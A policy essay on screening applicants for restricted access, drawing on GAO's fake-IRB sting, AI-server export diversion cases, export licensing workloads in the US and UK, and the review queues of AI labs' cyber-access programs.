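The best evidence on how reviewers handle applicants who lie comes from an undercover test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company with phony officials, a mailbox for an address, and a product that supposedly helped women heal after surgery. They wrote a deliberately vague study plan using information from the internet, forged a résumé and a medical license for a fictitious researcher, and sent everything to three private IRBs.

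They chose boards that initially asked for relatively little paperwork, so the results don't show how a typical board would have done. But a real fraudster would probably choose the same way.

One board approved the study unanimously, after asking for minor edits such as rewriting the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. The board described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, and the board took this to mean that the device needed no further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance.

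One of the other two boards asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The other asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record incisions during surgery. The investigators didn't have the expertise to answer and withdrew. A member of one board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

None of the three boards questioned the résumé or the counterfeit license. The two careful boards turned down a bad study without discovering that the company was fake, and a fraudster who knew more medicine might have got past them too. This is a problem for AI labs because hard technical questions would stop an impostor who knows nothing about security, but the people a lab most wants to keep out may be skilled enough to answer them very well.

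The investigators also invented an IRB. They registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) through an online form, then named it as the reviewer when their fake company applied for an "assurance", which researchers need to get HHS funding for human studies. HHS approved the application and listed both the fake IRB and the fake company in its public directories. The company put its assurance number on its website, and staff at one of the boards that rejected the study said the number had made the company look credible.

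HHS had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, and they didn't check whether the information was true. So a fake organization can have a genuine public listing. Anthropic's preference for evidence from public registries makes sense only for registries that verify their entries.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies Coast IRB, a Colorado company, as the board that approved the study. Coast said it had believed that its members' professional credentials protected the system, and it promised to reform every part of its review. BioWorld reported that its chief executive testified before Congress. HHS officials told the GAO that further checks on registrations and assurances wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff, because the later funding process would probably catch false information. Fourteen years later,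 GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) again called for better federal oversight.

### Trying another board

The GAO's fictitious IRB advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Some applicants evidently value speed, and some may value leniency. Looking for a board that will approve a study is called IRB shopping.

In 1998 the HHS inspector general reported hearing of "a few situations" in which researchers or sponsors who were unhappy with one review board had switched to another without telling the new board about the first. The inspector general recommended requiring them to disclose earlier reviews. The FDA asked for comments on such a rule in 2002 and abandoned the idea in 2006.

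FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) reports that most of the 55 comments came from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping, who didn't think it was a significant problem. Many worried that exchanging information would add work and delay reviews, especially for studies at several sites. The HHS office that oversees human research also had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly in HHS research. The FDA concluded that shopping either didn't happen or wasn't serious enough to justify a rule.

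The comments were weak evidence that shopping was rare. When a researcher quietly moves a study, the old board may not know where it went, and the new one may not know that another board had it first. The researchers who did know had little reason to tell the FDA. But supporters of disclosure had no good numbers either. In *Under scrutiny*, Helen Panageas, who worked at a New York hospital, says that boards without this information were "operating in a vacuum", while opponents reply that nobody had produced substantial evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. The GAO's test later showed that shopping could work, since an applicant refused by either careful board could have gone to Coast, but it didn't measure how often applicants did this.

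Honest researchers also have good reasons to seek a second opinion. Three of 12 British committees rejected the trial on feeding premature babies, and the other nine approved it. A researcher rejected by one of the three would reasonably want to try another committee. Disclosing the rejection would still allow this, and would show the next committee what the last one had objected to. But the next committee might simply defer to that decision, so one bad refusal could lead to refusals everywhere.

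A security firm that Anthropic turns down can then apply to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's list of what applicants should prepare doesn't include refusals by other labs. Asking about refusals would do little by itself, because an impostor could lie about them too. The labs could share their records of refusals, but those would include many honest firms. Sharing only confirmed cases of fraud would be fairer and would still make a false application riskier.

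### A false end user for AI servers

Export controls depend heavily on statements about who will use the goods. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged scheme to buy AI servers from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. Most of the servers contained chips that required a US license to export to China.

According to prosecutors, a partner messaged Tommy Shad English in June 2023 that "they just need more details" about English's company, customers and revenue. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." That October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company, and signed a certification that they weren't destined for China. English later paid more than $20 million toward the order.

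Then English asked the seller to add two partners to an email thread about the compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them had a company in China, and thought it odd that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker couldn't verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

In April 2024 English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller, this time for a different Thai company, and signed a certification naming that company as the end user. The second deal also failed. (Prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026. They are accusations, and the law presumes the three defendants innocent.)

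If the account is right, the signed statements stopped nobody. A check on the end user that didn't depend on the buyer's word did help, and the careless email may have too. The second order also shows why a seller should keep records by person as well as by company. A search for English's name would have found the first order, while a search for the second company's name might have found nothing. Anthropic collects a government ID from the administrator who applies, so it could also link applications from the same person.

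Requesters sometimes have to keep up the deception after they get approval. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a larger case, in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say that false documents got the orders through the manufacturer's internal checks, and that the buyer then repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with non-working replicas for an audit, and that one of them used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas before a government inspection.

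*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says that the compliance team at Supermicro, the manufacturer, put shipments on hold and started audits as the buyer's orders grew. But two of the accused worked for Supermicro, one of them a co-founder, and they allegedly got the holds lifted. One is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space. An impostor applying to an AI lab may likewise benefit more from an insider who can push the application through than from forged certificates.

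The third defendant, an outside broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the other employee hasn't appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant.

### Three tries at the same review

A hypothetical example shows the effect of repeated applications. A lab's program has 10,000 applicants, 1% of whom are malicious. Each review has an 80% chance of refusing a malicious applicant and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate one, regardless of earlier results. Refused applicants may apply twice more.

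| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,900 | 100 |
| Approved on the first try | 9,405 | 20 |
| Refused on the first try | 495 | 80 |
| Approved within three tries | 9,899 | 49 |

After one round, about one approved user in 470 is malicious, compared with one applicant in 100. By the earlier inequality, refusing everyone is now the better policy only if the harm from a misuse is more than about 470 times the benefit to an honest user, compared with 99 times before. This improvement is much smaller than the hundredfold gain in the earlier example.

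Of the 575 refused applicants, 86% are honest, so a lab that treated a refusal as a sign of bad intent would usually be wrong. Sharing lists of refusals would therefore be unfair.

If each review independently rejects a malicious applicant 80% of the time, three reviews all reject them with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so about 49% get in. About one in 203 approved users is then malicious. The extra tries also let in nearly all honest applicants, so banning retries would exclude some of them.

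Real retries aren't independent. The reasons for a refusal tend to persist, applicants change what they submit, and reviewers may remember them. Depending on which of these matters most, three tries could help an impostor a lot or hardly at all:

| What happens between tries | Chance of approval on each try | Approved out of 100 malicious applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Each review starts fresh | 20%, 20%, 20% | 49 |
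| The same evidence always gets the same answer | 100% for 20 applicants, 0% for the other 80 | 20 |
| Applicants learn from each refusal | 20%, 30%, 40% | 66 |
| Reviewers see earlier applications and grow suspicious | 20%, 10%, 5% | 32 |

A registry search for a firm that doesn't exist will fail however many times the requester applies. Repeated attempts are closest to independent when the outcome depends mostly on which reviewer handles the request. Disagreement among reviewers is therefore a security problem as well as unfair to applicants, because anyone who keeps applying is more likely to be approved eventually.

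The same applies to honest applicants. Reapplying helps a firm that got an unusually strict reviewer, but not one that will never have the required certificate, so in practice far fewer than 494 of the 495 would get access.

The 80% catch rate is invented, but a lab could estimate its own by copying the GAO. It could pay outsiders to set up convincing false applicants and send, say, 50 applications through the ordinary queue. If reviewers approved ten of them, the true rate of wrongful approval for impostors of that quality would probably be between about 9% and 31%. A better-funded impostor might succeed more often, but the test would still give much better evidence than waiting to discover that an approved applicant was a thief.

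### Tests that cost something to fake

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how to design a test when the person taking it can secretly falsify its inputs. One of their examples is the artist Simon Weckert, who made Google Maps show a traffic jam by walking along a Berlin street with a cart full of cell phones.

In their model, a decision-maker wants to approve only applicants who meet a standard, but every applicant wants approval. Applicants can make themselves look better than they are, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. They know how the test works before they decide whether to lie.

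If lying takes no effort and carries no penalty, no test of this kind can help. Every applicant will present whatever gets approved, so the decision-maker can only approve everyone or refuse everyone, depending on whether the average applicant is worth approving. A chat message claiming the owner's permission is close to this case, since a thief can type it as easily as a tester can.

If lying is expensive enough, the best test has an official standard higher than the one the lab actually wants firms to meet. In an invented example, a lab wants testing firms with at least one year of experience. Approval is worth $40,000 to a firm, and convincingly faking each year of experience costs $20,000. If the lab asks for three years, a firm with 11 months would have to fake 25 months, which would cost about $41,700, more than approval is worth. A firm with two years would have to fake only one, for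 $20,000, so it would still gain by applying. Every qualified firm gets in, but those with less than three years of experience have to exaggerate.

Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best test has to rely on it. The idea fits badly with a program like OpenAI's, in which applicants warrant that everything they submit is true. If the qualified firms are too honest to exaggerate, a higher standard keeps them out. But the model's costs can also come from changing behavior, so an honest firm might instead pay for a certificate it doesn't need, which is wasteful but doesn't require lying.

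When lying is moderately difficult, even the highest possible standard won't deter everyone. The best test then approves some unqualified applicants at random, so that they have less to gain from lying. When lying is very easy, the test also has to refuse some qualified applicants at random. No lab would grant exploit access by lottery, but offering a lower access tier may have an effect somewhat like that of random approval. A firm that already has Defense Access gains less by exaggerating its way into Red Team Access. The lower tier does less to reduce the incentive to lie for a thief who wants exploits.

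The decision-maker does better as lying gets more expensive relative to the value of approval. For labs, this ratio can worsen even if forgeries don't improve, because a new model can make approval more valuable. Suppose the next model makes approval worth $100,000. Under the three-year requirement, the firm with 11 months now gains by spending $41,700 on a lie. The lab would have to require six years to deter it, and few young firms could meet that. The server case shows how far people may go when the reward is large, since thousands of dummy servers are expensive but cost far less than $2.5 billion in sales.

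Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider tests that can detect falsification. The decision-maker can then trust a good result less the more falsification it sees, which discourages lying. Detection helps most when lying is easy. This suggests that labs should put less effort into requesting more documents and more into checking that the documents are real.

### Which defenses cost an impostor more

A requirement can discourage impostors even if it costs everyone the same, because impostors are less likely to be approved. Suppose a testing firm values approval at $20,000 and expects a 95% chance of getting it, so it will spend up to $19,000. A thief who values approval at $50,000 but expects a 20% chance will spend at most $10,000. A requirement that costs $12,000 therefore keeps out the thief but not the firm. It also keeps out an unpaid open-source maintainer who values approval at $2,000,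 and it doesn't stop a government-backed group that values approval at $1 million and would spend up to $200,000.

Evidence that reviewers can check at its source gives much better protection. A firm that already belongs to FIRST, the association of incident response teams, can send Anthropic a link in a minute, but an impostor has to earn the membership, take over a firm that has it, or fool the association. Facts that are easier to fake give less protection. A business address, for example, could look fine on a form even if the office is vacant. In a Houston chip-smuggling case, the conspirators allegedly used vacant office suites as business addresses, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

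Warranties are much less selective. A company with assets and a reputation will think carefully before signing one, while an impostor who plans to disappear will sign anything. OpenAI's terms may even discourage legitimate applicants, because an innocent mistake can breach them, and a small firm with a cautious lawyer could decide not to apply. A warranty that covered only knowingly false statements would lose little deterrence, since impostors know their statements are false. Warranties do help after a lie is discovered, because the lab can end access without proving misuse.

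Approving only named users makes it harder to pass access around. OpenAI approves specific user IDs and doesn't let customers share them with outsiders or sell the access. Anthropic's upper tiers admit only people on the team named in the application. These rules will barely affect an honest firm with a stable team, but they will affect one that relies on freelancers, because Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply for themselves. Neither rule stops an approved employee from giving a finished exploit to someone else.

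Biometric Update reports that, for individuals, OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the user's device. OpenAI's hardware keys protect approved accounts from theft, but a liar who passed the identity check can also buy one.

Retained data is more useful against diversion. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers before the inspectors arrived. A lab can check its own logs without notice, and customers can't replace them with fakes. Customers can still lie about why they made a request, and the logs don't show what happens to code after it is copied out of the lab's system. For honest firms, the main drawback is the risk to confidentiality, since their requests may contain details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's retention exemption may be reasonable for a bank with strict duties to its customers, but it removes a check that smaller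 firms have to accept.

The seven-day wait before reapplying to Anthropic's program delays an impostor's third attempt by only two weeks, plus the time the reviews take. A patient impostor can tolerate that more easily than a tester whose client has an unrepaired flaw. Applicants also can't edit or withdraw an application after submitting it, so an honest firm that attached the wrong document may have to wait for a refusal and then another week. Letting applicants correct such mistakes within a day or so, with both versions kept on file, would help honest firms without giving an impostor a fresh start.

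The wait before reapplying would be more effective if reviewers always compared the new application with the old one. A new certificate is a good reason to change the decision, but if the applicant now describes its customers differently, reviewers have reason to ask why. Anthropic doesn't say on its program page whether reviewers make this comparison.

### Independent researchers

The strongest evidence tends to come from institutions, so the defenses that work best against impostors also shut out people who work alone. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't include developing exploits. A testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with one recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, as evidence, but an independent researcher with ten such credits can't.

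The credits are equally easy to check in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. A firm can attest to background checks, managed devices and limits on network traffic, and it has a business to lose. One person with a laptop offers fewer of these assurances. But a firm with two testers may not have much more to lose than an established researcher whose income depends on their reputation.

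New firms have a similar problem, as do researchers whose best work is confidential. Certification exams cost money and may be hard to take in some countries. A thief with a rich backer can get around these obstacles more easily than an honest student.

A lab could offer individuals a narrower version of the upper tier, based on facts it can check. For example, it could let a researcher with several recent CVE credits, a verified ID and a hardware key develop exploits, but only for flaws that already have a public fix, and with full data retention. This would still carry some risk, because many systems stay unpatched after a fix comes out. The lab could start with a few dozen researchers and compare their logs with those of approved firms before deciding whether working alone is a sign of higher risk.

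## Volume and delay, and what export licensing shows about them

Every check that makes lying harder also takes a reviewer's time, which delays honest applicants. Export licensing offices handle tens of thousands of applications a year and, unlike the AI labs, publish how long their decisions take.

### From classification to the President

Suppose a company in Ohio wants to sell a precision machine tool to a factory in India. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Whether the sale needs a license depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

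A product's classification determines which export rules apply to it. Companies can classify their own products or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to do it. According to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, an official classification took 201 days on average in the year to September 2023, about five times as long as the 38-day average for a license.

If the company needs a license, it tells BIS who will use the machine and for what. BIS checks the parties against its watch lists and can refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approving the application, refusing it or returning it without action. Applications are typically returned because they were incomplete or the sale never needed a license. The departments can also propose conditions, such as a ban on sending certain technology on to China.

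If the departments disagree, Executive Order 12981, signed in 1995, sets out how the dispute moves up and how long each step may take:

| Step | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 |
| Review | Each department makes its own recommendation | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The committee's chair | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | A majority of its members, at assistant secretary level | 16, including 5 to appeal |
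| Export Administration Review Board | A majority of its members, at cabinet level | 16, including 5 to appeal |
| The President | The President | 5 to appeal |

The steps in an export license review add up to 90 days, though some delays, such as a check on the buyer overseas, don't count toward that total. A department that misses its 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection, so it can't block a sale by ignoring the application. An AI lab could use a similar default for its lowest access tier, but it would be reckless to approve exploit development because a reviewer was late.

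Few license applications reach the higher levels of review. Of the 37,943 that BIS processed in fiscal 2023, 614 reached the Operating Committee and 45 went on to the next level.

Some of those disputes may have had little to do with the merits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials in the other departments had trouble seeing everything BIS knew about a buyer because the records were in several systems. They sometimes recommended refusal just to start a dispute, since BIS would then share more information.

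Defense officials also told GAO about seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing this for five and considered those conditions redundant or irrelevant. The Defense officials found out only when they searched old licenses for precedents. A lab's reviewers could also learn late that their conditions had been removed if the lab records what they recommended but not the conditions that took effect.

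### What the average wait leaves out

In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85% of the applications it processed, returned 13% and refused 2%. Like a lab's approval rate, the low refusal rate is a poor measure of how strict BIS is, because companies that expect a refusal often don't apply, and an approval with strict conditions counts the same as one with none.

The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The report's main text does not break the applications down by outcome.

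Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* reported in February 2025 that BIS had put applications on hold and faced a backlog. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story that relies mostly on unnamed sources, says the pause lasted for months and that nearly a fifth of the licensing division's staff had left. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of that year for licenses to export to allies such as Canada and Japan, according to their trade association.

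A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that the administration's tighter control hadn't caused a backlog. The person attributed the fall in processed licenses partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications.

The official average seems to support that account. It was already 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown since 2023 came before the pause. But the average covers only applications that BIS has decided. An office that decides 80 easy applications in 30 days each and leaves 20 hard ones undecided for a year can report an average of 30 days.

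In August 2026, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reported that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Of the companies surveyed, 56% said that comparable licenses had taken one to three months before the current administration. Companies that trade with China probably see the slowest part of the system, but the average processing time leaves out their undecided applications. A lab should therefore publish how long its undecided applications have been pending, along with the average time for decided ones.

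Pressure on licensing staff had been building for years. The number of applications processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, while the licensing division had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Applications per position rose from roughly 114 to 174, in a division that also writes regulations.

Senior officials can become a bottleneck too. According to Transport Topics, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. BIS handles 30,500 applications a year, or about 122 per working day, so spending two minutes on each would take Kessler about four hours a day. He reportedly told companies that complained about delays to call and get their license approved. That is quick for a chipmaker with lobbyists in Washington, but a small exporter may not know it can call.

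### Exceptions, presumptions and approved buyers

Licensing offices cope with volume largely by avoiding individual decisions, most simply by no longer requiring a license. After BIS reduced its requirements for defense-related exports to Australia and the United Kingdom, applications for those countries fell by about 50% in early 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). Total applications fell by only about 15% that year, so the rule change probably caused most of the drop.

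A license exception lets a company export goods that normally require a license without applying for one, if the sale meets published conditions. In fiscal 2023, American companies exported $18.2 billion of goods under license exceptions and $8.5 billion under licenses. By value, BIS authorized more than two thirds of this trade through published conditions rather than individual applications.

Under a presumption, exporters still have to apply, but the licensing officer starts from a default decision. If the default is approval, the officer grants the license unless there is a reason to refuse it; if the default is denial, the applicant has to show why its case deserves different treatment. Exporters can read the presumption before applying, so BIS receives fewer applications that have little chance of approval.

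BIS can also approve a buyer in advance through its validated end-user program, which lets American companies ship listed items to an approved factory without a license for each shipment. They made 411 such shipments in fiscal 2023. This closely resembles how the labs approve a security team once and then let it make thousands of requests. The program has the same weakness, because BIS has to notice if an approved factory changes. At the end of 2025, BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the program, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

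### Britain's individual and open licenses

The British system makes the choice between deciding cases and writing rules unusually visible, because it offers three kinds of license for different amounts of repetition:

- A standard individual license covers specified goods for a specified recipient, usually for two years.
- An open individual license lets one company make repeated shipments of specified goods to specified destinations or recipients.
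- An open general license is available to any exporter that registers and meets its conditions.

The UK government received 14,849 applications for standard individual licenses and 444 for open individual licenses in 2025, according to its *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). Exporters registered 1,192 times for open general licenses. The open licenses save far more work than one would infer from these numbers, because one registration can replace many applications.

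| Outcome in 2025 | Standard individual | Open individual |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 10,414 (69%) | 247 (62%) |
| Refused or rejected | 501 (3%) | 44 (11%) |
| No license required | 2,865 (19%) | 4 (1%) |
| Withdrawn, stopped or unsuitable | 1,226 (8%) | 101 (26%) |

(Officials also revoked four standard licenses.)

A company that is refused an open license can still apply for individual licenses, which officials review case by case. They often refuse open licenses because they want to examine each recipient.

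In almost a fifth of the decisions on standard licenses, the exporter hadn't needed one. That is a lot of avoidable work. Labs probably get similar applications from people who could already do their work with the public model, since Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need its program for everyday secure development. A short questionnaire before the application could catch many of them.

The government aims to decide 70% of standard applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. In 2025, 87% of these applications went through its new computer system. It decided 53% of those within 20 working days and 91% within 60, with a median of 19. For applications on the old system, the figures were 51% and 72%. The government has met the 60-day target only twice since introducing it in 2013.

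Companies' actual waits are longer than these figures because both systems leave out the days an applicant spends answering questions, and the new one restarts the count whenever the applicant amends the application. For the same reason, the British median is not directly comparable with the American average, which also differs in counting calendar days.

The UK Government attributes the missed targets more to a growing share of complex cases than to the number of applications, which stayed fairly steady. Staff also had to learn the new system. Officials have started assessing some similar complex applications in batches, which is a small step from case-by-case decisions toward a rule. Once they have agreed on an answer for 15 similar shipments, they have most of what they need to write a general license for later ones.

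All these devices save work by settling part of the answer before the next application arrives:

| Device | What officials settle in advance | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | The likely answer | Whether this case is unusual enough to overcome it |
| Validated end user | Whether a buyer may receive the listed items | Whether to keep the buyer on the list |
| Open individual license | Which repeated shipments a company may make | Whether its shipments stay within the license |
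| License exception or general license | Which sales anyone may make | Whether exporters met the conditions |

Officials know less about each shipment when they decide more in advance. The holder of an open individual license doesn't have to say beforehand how much it will ship. It reports its use of the license once a year, so officials learn about shipments afterward, much as a lab learns from its logs what an approved team has done.

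Exporters can also ask the British government whether it has concerns about a particular customer. Officials answered 9,827 such inquiries in 2025 and sent a warning in 1,085 cases. This gives a company an answer before it invests in a deal. Some developers building on OpenAI's models wanted the same thing when OpenAI stopped reviewing applications.

Refused applicants can appeal to a senior official who took no part in the original decision. Officials finished 91 appeals in 2025, in a median of 36 days, and overturned four refusals. The low success rate could mean that the original refusals were sound or that senior officials are reluctant to overrule colleagues. Applicants still get a second review, which Anthropic's December program page doesn't offer.

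### A backlog of 1,200 applications

An invented example shows why these devices matter. An office receives 100 applications each working day and can decide 80, so after 60 working days it has a backlog of 20 × 60 = 1,200. A new applicant must wait for the office to clear that backlog, which takes 1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 working days.

The office then tries to catch up:

| Change on day 60 | Effect on the backlog | Working days to clear it |
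|---|---|---|
| None | Grows by 20 a day | Never |
| Hire 25% more reviewers | Stops growing | Never |
| Screen out the 20% of new applications that need no permission | Stops growing | Never |
| Give a general permission to half of new applicants | Shrinks by 30 a day | 40 |
| Give the same permission to half of those already waiting, too | Drops to 600, then shrinks by 30 a day | 20 |

Hiring a quarter more staff is expensive and does little more than stop the wait from growing. The office then decides 100 applications a day, which shortens the wait slightly, but 1,200 applicants are still in line. The general permission works much better because it leaves the office with more reviewers than it needs for new applications.

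The example overstates how much a general permission helps, though, because it assumes that all applications take equally long. Officials will mostly write general permissions for easy cases. Suppose that half the applications are easy and take one hour each, and the other half take three. With 160 hours of reviewing time a day, the office can review 80 applications at an average of two hours each.

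If the general permission covers the easy half, the 50 hard applications that still arrive each day take 150 hours to review. That leaves ten hours a day for the 2,400-hour backlog, which would take 240 days to clear, or 180 if the permission also covers the easy cases already waiting. A lab that moves half its applicants to a general permission may therefore find that its backlog shrinks less than it expected.

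The damage from a wait depends on when it occurs. For a penetration tester who needs to test an unrepaired flaw, waiting 15 working days could be almost as bad as a refusal. But the labs approve the tester's firm before it has any particular flaw to test, so a firm that applies early waits only once. Delays do the most damage to firms that discover in the middle of a job that they need permission.

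### The policy behind case-by-case review

An office can review every application individually and still give nearly everyone the same answer. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on exports of some advanced chips to China. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that met certain security, testing and production criteria, as Miller & Chevalier describe. A company that applied in December and again in February, with the same chip, buyer and intended use, could have had a much better chance the second time.

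The policy had tightened a year earlier, in 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which companies had previously been able to sell without a license. BIS also became much stricter about sales to foreign organizations on its Entity List, which generally can't receive controlled goods without a license. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licenses for these sales, compared with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

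The first number covers four years, so a fairer comparison is about 131 licenses a quarter under Biden and five a quarter afterwards. BIS described the earlier practice as rubber-stamping. The numbers show that the policy changed, but not how many of the earlier approvals did harm or how many companies stopped applying because they expected a refusal.

Officials can also strengthen or weaken a presumption without replacing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, gives some chip designers fewer ways to overcome the presumptions that apply to them. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of chip controls. Companies had spent months preparing for that rule or lobbying against it, but the government never enforced it.

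Changes to the criteria can also cause delays, because officials may have to reread applications they had almost finished reviewing, and companies may resubmit ones they had given up on. A lab has the same problem each time it releases a model or rearranges its tiers. It could reduce the extra work by deciding pending applications under the old criteria and asking for more evidence only from firms that want the new model.

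### The order of June 12

The order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, applied export controls to AI models themselves. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, even Anthropic's own employees, according to RUSI. (US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which probably explains this.)

An ordinary license concerns a known buyer, but this order made access depend on each user's nationality. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check that, so it cut everyone off, much as it had blocked nearly all biology in Fable 5.

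The models returned on July 1, after 19 days, less than a third of the time an average export license took in 2025. But a license applicant hasn't shipped anything yet, while Anthropic's customers lost models they had already started using.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice, even though its June executive order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement. If so, companies face the burden of a license without the usual procedure. An exporter of machine tools can look up which items BIS controls, and the licensing process has a deadline and a path for resolving disputes. RUSI points out that the executive order uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government may preview, so outsiders can't see the criteria. It contrasts this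 with the EU's AI Act, which gives officials published legal powers to request information and evaluate models.

The government could reply that it can't wait 90 days for a committee to meet when a model already on sale has a dangerous flaw. That is a good argument for an emergency power, but it doesn't justify an unlimited one. An order could expire after, say, 14 days unless officials gave the company written reasons and a way to challenge them. The June order may have been an exception, but the government showed that it can withdraw a model much faster than it can usually license a machine tool.

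### How Anthropic's targets changed

Anthropic publishes target times for its Cyber Verification Program, and successive versions of the page show how the targets changed as the program grew. The July version is titled *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

| Version of the page | What the applicant wants | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | The single level of access | 2 business days |
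| October 2026 | Any of the three tiers | 7 business days |
| December 2026 | Defense Access | 2 days |
| December 2026 | Red Team Access | 2 weeks, with reviews running late |
| December 2026 | Specialized Access | No target |
| December 2026 | Approval to serve customers | About a week |

For a firm that wants to write exploits, the target for handling an application rose from two business days in July to two weeks in December, and Anthropic was missing the December target. The firm also needs approval for client work, and access to Mythos through a cloud provider starts about five business days after approval. However, the December applicant can get access to Mythos models, which the July program didn't include.

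The December split fits the queue example. Many applicants need only defensive access, so Anthropic moved them into a separate line with lighter requirements and a two-day target. The harder applications stayed in the original line, which grew. The October target had covered both simple and difficult cases, and it was too slow for a bug hunter and may have been unrealistic for a red team.

These are targets, so they don't show how long anyone waited. An applicant who reads that reviews are running late can't tell whether to expect three weeks or three months. Anthropic advises applicants whose reviews are late not to reapply or contact support, which keeps the line from getting longer but gives them no new information. Even a simple weekly figure, such as the submission date of the oldest undecided application, would help a firm decide whether to accept a job.

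Anthropic's applicants also lost the option to appeal. In July, the company said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake and offered a form for reports and appeals. By December it only invited applicants to reapply, which returns them to the queue and lengthens everyone else's wait. OpenAI was stricter at one point. In the forum thread *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI support told users that its cyber verification "does not support retries or appeals". That keeps the queue short but leaves mistaken rejections uncorrected.

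### Whether AI could review the applications

AI labs can use AI to increase their review capacity. In the queue example, AI that cut the time per application by 20% would raise capacity from 80 to 100 a day and stop the backlog from growing. A 25% cut would clear the backlog in 180 days, and a 50% cut would clear it in 20. The AI could save this time without making any decisions, by checking registrations, finding missing documents and summarizing the rest for a person.

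The evidence so far that AI can speed up licensing is encouraging. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has shortened its license reviews with AI, according to its chief data officer, Basia Sall. But a nuclear license involves much more paperwork than an application from a security firm, so AI can save more reading time there. The claim also comes from an official in charge of the technology, and the faster reviews may not be as good.

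Export licensing gives a more cautionary example. In October 2024, BIS began using an automated system to screen foreign companies named in license applications. Miller (2025), in *BIS Touts Automated Screening Tool in Use Since October 2024*, reports that it screened 17,500 applications in under six months, compared with about 800 a year before. (The 800 can't be all applications, since BIS processed nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023. It probably counts those that staff screened by hand.)

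Miller also reports that 18–20% of screened applications were refused or returned to the applicant, up from about 1%. BIS was already refusing or returning 15% of all applications in 2023, so the 1% must measure something narrower. The real increase was probably much smaller, and people had probably missed fewer problems than the reported figures imply.

The average wait didn't fall in the system's first full year, though the pause, the shutdown and the loss of staff could easily have hidden an improvement. But faster screening doesn't shorten the time an application then spends with another department or an under secretary, and each suspicious company the software finds makes more work for somebody. Similarly, AI couldn't do much to speed up the US government's part in reviewing applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

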